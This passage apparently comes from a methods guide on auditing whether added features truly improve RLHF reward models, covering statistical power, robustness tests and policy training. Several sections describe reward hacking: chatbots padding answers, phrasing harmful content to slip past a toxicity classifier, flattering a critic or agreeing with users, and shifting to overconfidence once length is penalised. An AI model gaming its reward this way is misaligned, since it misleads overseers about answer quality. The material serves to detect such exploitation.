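Miller recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. For each pair, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the feature model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average $\bar d$. Its clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

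$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

If the pairs from a prompt tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and increased it by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages.

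For planning, a simpler formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. RewardBench's 984 code pairs are also clustered, since they come from 164 problems in six programming languages. With the same correlation, they would be equivalent to only about 410 independent pairs. The auditor should measure the correlation between the differences $d_i$ directly, since that is the one that matters in an audit.

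Clustering should matter little for HelpSteer2, which has only two responses for almost every prompt. OASST1 stores its messages as branching conversations, and one conversation can supply several test pairs, so the auditor should group them by conversation.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 maths problems either from 100 templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time instead of 95%. Estimating $\rho$ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised this to 93–98% when problems came from few sources. An auditor with few prompts can likewise estimate $\rho$ from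 results on a larger preference dataset and widen the interval to match.

### How many pairs and runs a 2-point gain needs

Suppose a feature changes the verdict on a share $D$ of pairs and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. For models that give one fixed verdict per pair, Miller's sample-size formula becomes approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2D}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,D}{\delta^2}.$$

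The next table applies it to a 2-point gain, so $\delta=0.02$.

| Verdicts changed | Independent pairs needed | Pairs needed with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 2,940 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 8,830 |

With 416 pairs and 22% of verdicts changed, the smallest gain the test would detect 80% of the time is 6.4 points. All the gains on OASST1 in the original paper are smaller than that. Gains of about 4 points can still reach significance on such a small test set, but mostly when chance has inflated them.

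The auditor also needs enough training runs. If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 7 runs of each model, even with an unlimited test set. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it takes about 63.

Since both kinds of variation affect the same gain, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{D}{n}+\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k},$$

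with the standard deviations written as fractions, so that 1.3 points is 0.013. A study with 4,000 pairs, 20% of verdicts changed and 7 runs of each model would have a standard error of about 1 point, which gives only about an even chance of detecting a 2-point gain. Doubling both numbers to 8,000 pairs and 14 runs restores the 80% chance. This is slightly cautious, because averaging over runs also removes some of the variation in the first term.

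### Why significance tests can't settle Case A

With HH-RLHF's 8,550 test pairs, the best model's text-only accuracy has a standard error of only half a point. Its 11-point gain means it judges about 940 more pairs correctly. Even if as many verdicts changed as the two accuracies allow, $z$ would be 15. The smallest gain from a single feature, 2 points for refusal, would have a $z$ of at least 2.5. Rounding adds more uncertainty than sampling here, because Oprea and Bâra report accuracy to two decimal places, so each gain could be off by up to a point.

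The reported results don't include the spread over seeds, but the spread of gains across the ten models is a rough substitute. The gains average 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. If each gain is the difference between two single runs, a standard deviation across seeds of more than about 0.9 points per run would usually have produced a wider spread. Neither a lucky seed nor a lucky test set can plausibly explain gains of 7 to 11 points in all ten models.

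A large $z$ shows only that the two models really differ on this test set. If the code leaked labels by centring the chosen and rejected columns separately, the leak would affect every test pair in every run. Doubling the test set would raise $z$ by about 41% without making the leak any easier to detect. An undertrained baseline would cause the same problem, because its disadvantage would also recur with every seed.

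## Testing whether the gain holds outside the original test set

Repeated runs on one test set can't show whether the gain holds elsewhere, so the auditor has to change the test. The options, from least to most demanding, are to edit the existing responses, score a different dataset, use the reward model to pick the best of several new answers, and train a chatbot against the reward model. Each test needs both the model with the added feature and the text-only baseline, because the auditor is checking whether the gap between them persists.

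### Editing the responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edited RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The edits include paraphrasing the text, adding typos, surrounding the text with quotation marks, and renaming the variables in a program. It also trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

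| RewardBench section | Standard, original text | Standard, edited text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model is more accurate than the other model in all four sections of the original benchmark, but less accurate in three of them after the edits. A gain from an added feature could reverse in the same way.

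One of the edits would be a good test of Case B. In every maths pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics and found that accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. If GazeReward's large gains on RewardBench come from recognising this format, the swap should shrink or reverse them.

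The auditor has to recompute the added feature from the edited text. Suppose paraphrasing lowers a text-only baseline from 72% to 67%. If an 11-point gain is real, the model with the feature should still score around 78%. If the gain depends on wording, that model should also score near 67%. Automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, so people should check a sample. Some edits also change the property the feature is meant to measure. For example, rewording an insult politely should lower its toxicity score.

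For length and formatting, a more direct test uses pairs of equally good responses that differ only on the surface. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared score difference over such pairs. Applied to a reward model $r$, with $y_i'$ as the edited version of response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, the measure is

$$E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i')\big)^2.$$

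Dividing $E$ by the average squared difference on ordinary pairs makes models with different score scales comparable. If the added feature raises this ratio, the model relies more on surface features than it did before. According to the theory behind *Selective Tie Learning*, more preference data from the same source won't remove that reliance, because the new data will contain the same correlation.

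Auditors can also plant an artifact in the data and test how readily a model picks it up. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF's training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while the accuracy of their design, CausalRM, fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. If an added feature makes a model more vulnerable to a planted phrase, it probably also makes real artifacts easier to exploit.

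### Scoring a different dataset

The next test applies both trained models, without retraining, to response pairs from different chatbots, labeled by different annotators. Accuracy usually drops substantially. The standard reward model that scored 70.6% on HH-RLHF averaged 59.7% on four other datasets, with scores ranging from 54.2% on SHP to 68.2% on MT-Bench.

A real gain should therefore shrink too. In Case A, adding the four features raised accuracy from 72% to 83%. If text-only accuracy fell to 60% on a new dataset and the features lost signal in the same proportion as the text, adding them would raise accuracy to about 64% under the earlier model of independent, normally distributed terms. Detecting a gain of that size takes roughly 1,100 independent pairs if the features change 20% of the verdicts. No gain, or a loss, would suggest that the original gain was an artifact of HH-RLHF.

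A gain can fail to carry over to a new dataset even when the feature is informative in both, because the feature can point in opposite directions, as refusals do in Arena votes and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Length can also change direction. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPE, includes a reward model that simply prefers longer answers. It scores 50% on maths problems and 31% on programming problems. If ties are rare, a rule that always picks the shorter program would score about 69%, better than all but one of the 15 real reward models and AI judges compared.

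The auditor can separate these explanations by refitting only the weights on the added feature with half of the new dataset, then testing on the other half. If the gain returns, the feature carries information that the new annotators weigh differently. If it doesn't, the original gain was probably specific to the first dataset.

Tests on edited responses or new datasets can miss a leak in the code that prepares the features. For example, a script that centres the chosen and rejected columns separately will also do this to paraphrases and to any new dataset stored in two columns. Before preparing the features, the auditor should randomly shuffle the two responses in each pair between the columns.

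### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers to each prompt and a reward model picks one. The auditor has both reward models choose from the same answers, then compares their picks by a standard that neither model uses, such as the correct result of a maths problem or the votes of new annotators.

This test removes two sources of false gains. The feature code can't leak the chosen or rejected labels, because the answers have none when it runs. And a feature that only identifies an answer's source can't distinguish the candidates, because one chatbot writes them all.

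If the gain is real, the model with the feature picks better answers, and its advantage holds as N, the number of answers it chooses from, grows. An artifact raises reward scores without improving the chosen answers. Their quality may even fall at large N, because a bigger pool is more likely to include an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Frick and colleagues found this decline in many reward models on a programming test.

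The auditor should also record the length of the answers the reward model picks. If lengths are normally distributed, the longest of 16 answers to the same prompt is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model whose scores correlate at 0.3 with length among those answers will pick answers about 0.5 standard deviations longer than average. If an added feature raises that correlation to 0.6, the excess length doubles.

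Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tasks, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the correlation doesn't show that a 3-point gain between two good models matters.

The two models from *reWordBench* are a counterexample. The model with the penalty had lower accuracy on every section of RewardBench, but it led to better answers, both when it picked the best of 64 answers and when its picks were used to train a chatbot. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers in up to 59% of comparisons.

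*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain from a text-derived signal held outside the original test set. A small network reconstructs the prompt from the response, and its error indicates how far the response strays from the request. Using this error in training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-N selection, the responses picked by the new model were shorter and won more often after a correction for length. By itself, however, the error separated chosen from rejected responses no better than chance.

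### Training a chatbot against the reward model

The most expensive test is to train the same chatbot twice, once against each reward model, and compare the results at several points during training. Independent ratings of quality rise along with the reward if the gain is real, but stall or fall while the reward keeps rising if the gain is an artifact.

Accuracy is a much weaker guide to results in PPO training than in best-of-N selection. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, roughly 60. A 10-point gain within that range may therefore make no difference to the trained chatbot. The chatbot's performance dropped sharply when it and the reward model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top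 score.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to rank a chatbot's own answers, trained a copy of the chatbot on each model's rankings with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users to rate the copies. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the copies' ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. All nine were also among the stronger models on RewardBench, which leaves little variation for its scores to explain. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the untrained chatbot.

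The maths experiments by Yang, Yang and colleagues show how badly reward model accuracy can mislead. The team trained the same chatbot with PPO against four reward models and tested it on two familiar maths benchmarks and five unfamiliar ones.

| Reward model | Its accuracy, familiar | Its accuracy, unfamiliar | Chatbot's accuracy, familiar | Chatbot's accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
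| None (before PPO) | | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's pairwise accuracy is within 2 points of the standard reward model's on both test sets, yet the chatbot trained against it lost 30 points on the unfamiliar problems. The chatbot's reward kept rising as its answers got worse. InfoRM is a competitor's method, and different PPO settings might have prevented the collapse. Even so, an audit that measured only pairwise accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong.

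### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to write. The paper's lower bound on training time is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of those scores, averaged over prompts, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly and still train the chatbot slowly.

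Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which gave a second reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.111. A small chatbot improved more slowly when trained with this model than with models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the chatbot's own answers correctly. Less accurate models do eventually harm the chatbot, because long training exploits their mistakes. For best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

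The experiment also shows why the auditor should measure the gain on the chatbot's own answers. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback's pairs scored 76.2% on that dataset and 58.7% on pairs of the chatbot's answers. Another, trained on the chatbot's answers, scored 63.0% on UltraFeedback and 66.0% on the chatbot's answers. An auditor who looked only at UltraFeedback accuracy would have chosen the first model, which was worse for training the chatbot. Before comparing how well a feature model and its baseline train a chatbot, the auditor should also rescale both sets of scores to the same range, because a change of scale alone could look like better training.

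### Features that a chatbot can change directly

A reward model can learn to favour length from the text alone, but an explicit length input gives the chatbot a simple number to push. In RLHF, a penalty with strength $\beta$ normally keeps the chatbot close to its original version $\pi_0$. The best chatbot under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward includes the term $wf$, where the feature $f$ is normally distributed among the original answers with standard deviation $s$ and is unrelated to the rest of the reward. Training fully against this reward with KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ shifts the average of $f$ by $ws/\beta$ standard deviations. If $ws=0.1$, a response one standard deviation higher on the feature wins only 52.5% of otherwise even pairs, so the term would barely affect accuracy. But *RewardBench 2* uses $\beta=0.05$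 in its main PPO runs, and at that value the average would shift by 2 standard deviations. Training that stops early would produce only part of this shift.

A feature also has to exist when the chatbot writes a new answer. Some of those that look good in a finished dataset don't.

| Added feature | Available for a new answer? | A way to raise the reward without a better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Pad or cut the text |
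| Toxicity score | Yes, by running the classifier | Phrase harmful content in ways the classifier misses |
| Refusal | Yes | Add or avoid stock phrases |
| Prompt-response similarity | Yes | Repeat the question |
| Predicted gaze | Yes, by running the gaze network | Choose words or symbols with unusual predicted reading times |
| Critique | Yes, at the cost of one critique per answer | Write to please the critic |
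| User's earlier choices | Only for returning users | Agree with the user's known opinions |
| Measured gaze or response time | No | |

Features that compare the two responses in a pair, such as which one is longer, can't be computed when the reward model scores a single answer. During policy training, the auditor should track the average of every added feature. If the average toxicity score falls to zero while human raters see no improvement in safety, the chatbot has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the toxicity classifier.

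Lu and colleagues use the signal only during training, which avoids the extra input, but a chatbot might still raise its score by restating the prompt. Their derivation shows that the resulting reward model learns to subtract a multiple of the reconstruction error from its ordinary score. The signal is also unreliable for refusals, which can look off-topic even when they are the right answer, and the training procedure ignores it when it conflicts too strongly with the label. The similarity feature in Case A could also make correct refusals look off-topic.

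### What happens when developers remove a bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a reward for length can lead the model trained on it to exploit something else instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against a strong Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four seeds for each setting.

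| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (ROC-AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open answers | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test nor the rate at which the chatbot gave in to users changed significantly. RLHF without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the chatbot replaced length with confidence. That fits the results, but shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning.

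They also prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can rule this out. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, another surface feature such as confidence, and true quality, all normally distributed among the original chatbot's answers. Removing length from the reward changes the trained chatbot's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

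The correction lowers quality if the chatbot's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. This relationship between length and quality depends on the chatbot, so the same reward model with the same benchmark results can help one chatbot and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on at least two chatbots of different origin, and reporting the length, confidence and flattery of the answers as well as their correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

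One published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher on general questions, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models tended to score longer answers higher. In tests of this correction and another, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. A length correction can therefore lower accuracy, though this result doesn't show that a penalty on long answers was the cause.

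If a length feature helps predict votes on new pairs from the same kind of users, its gain in predicting those votes is real, if modest. Dismissing every gain from a length feature as false would be too strict, since length control can also erase a real improvement.

Length deserves far more suspicion as a training signal, because a chatbot trained to raise its reward will learn to pad its answers before it learns to improve their content. Before using such a feature in RLHF, a developer should have annotators compare the feature model's best-of-N picks with the baseline's picks of about the same length. If the advantage disappears, the feature helps the reward model predict what people choose but not recognize what makes an answer better.
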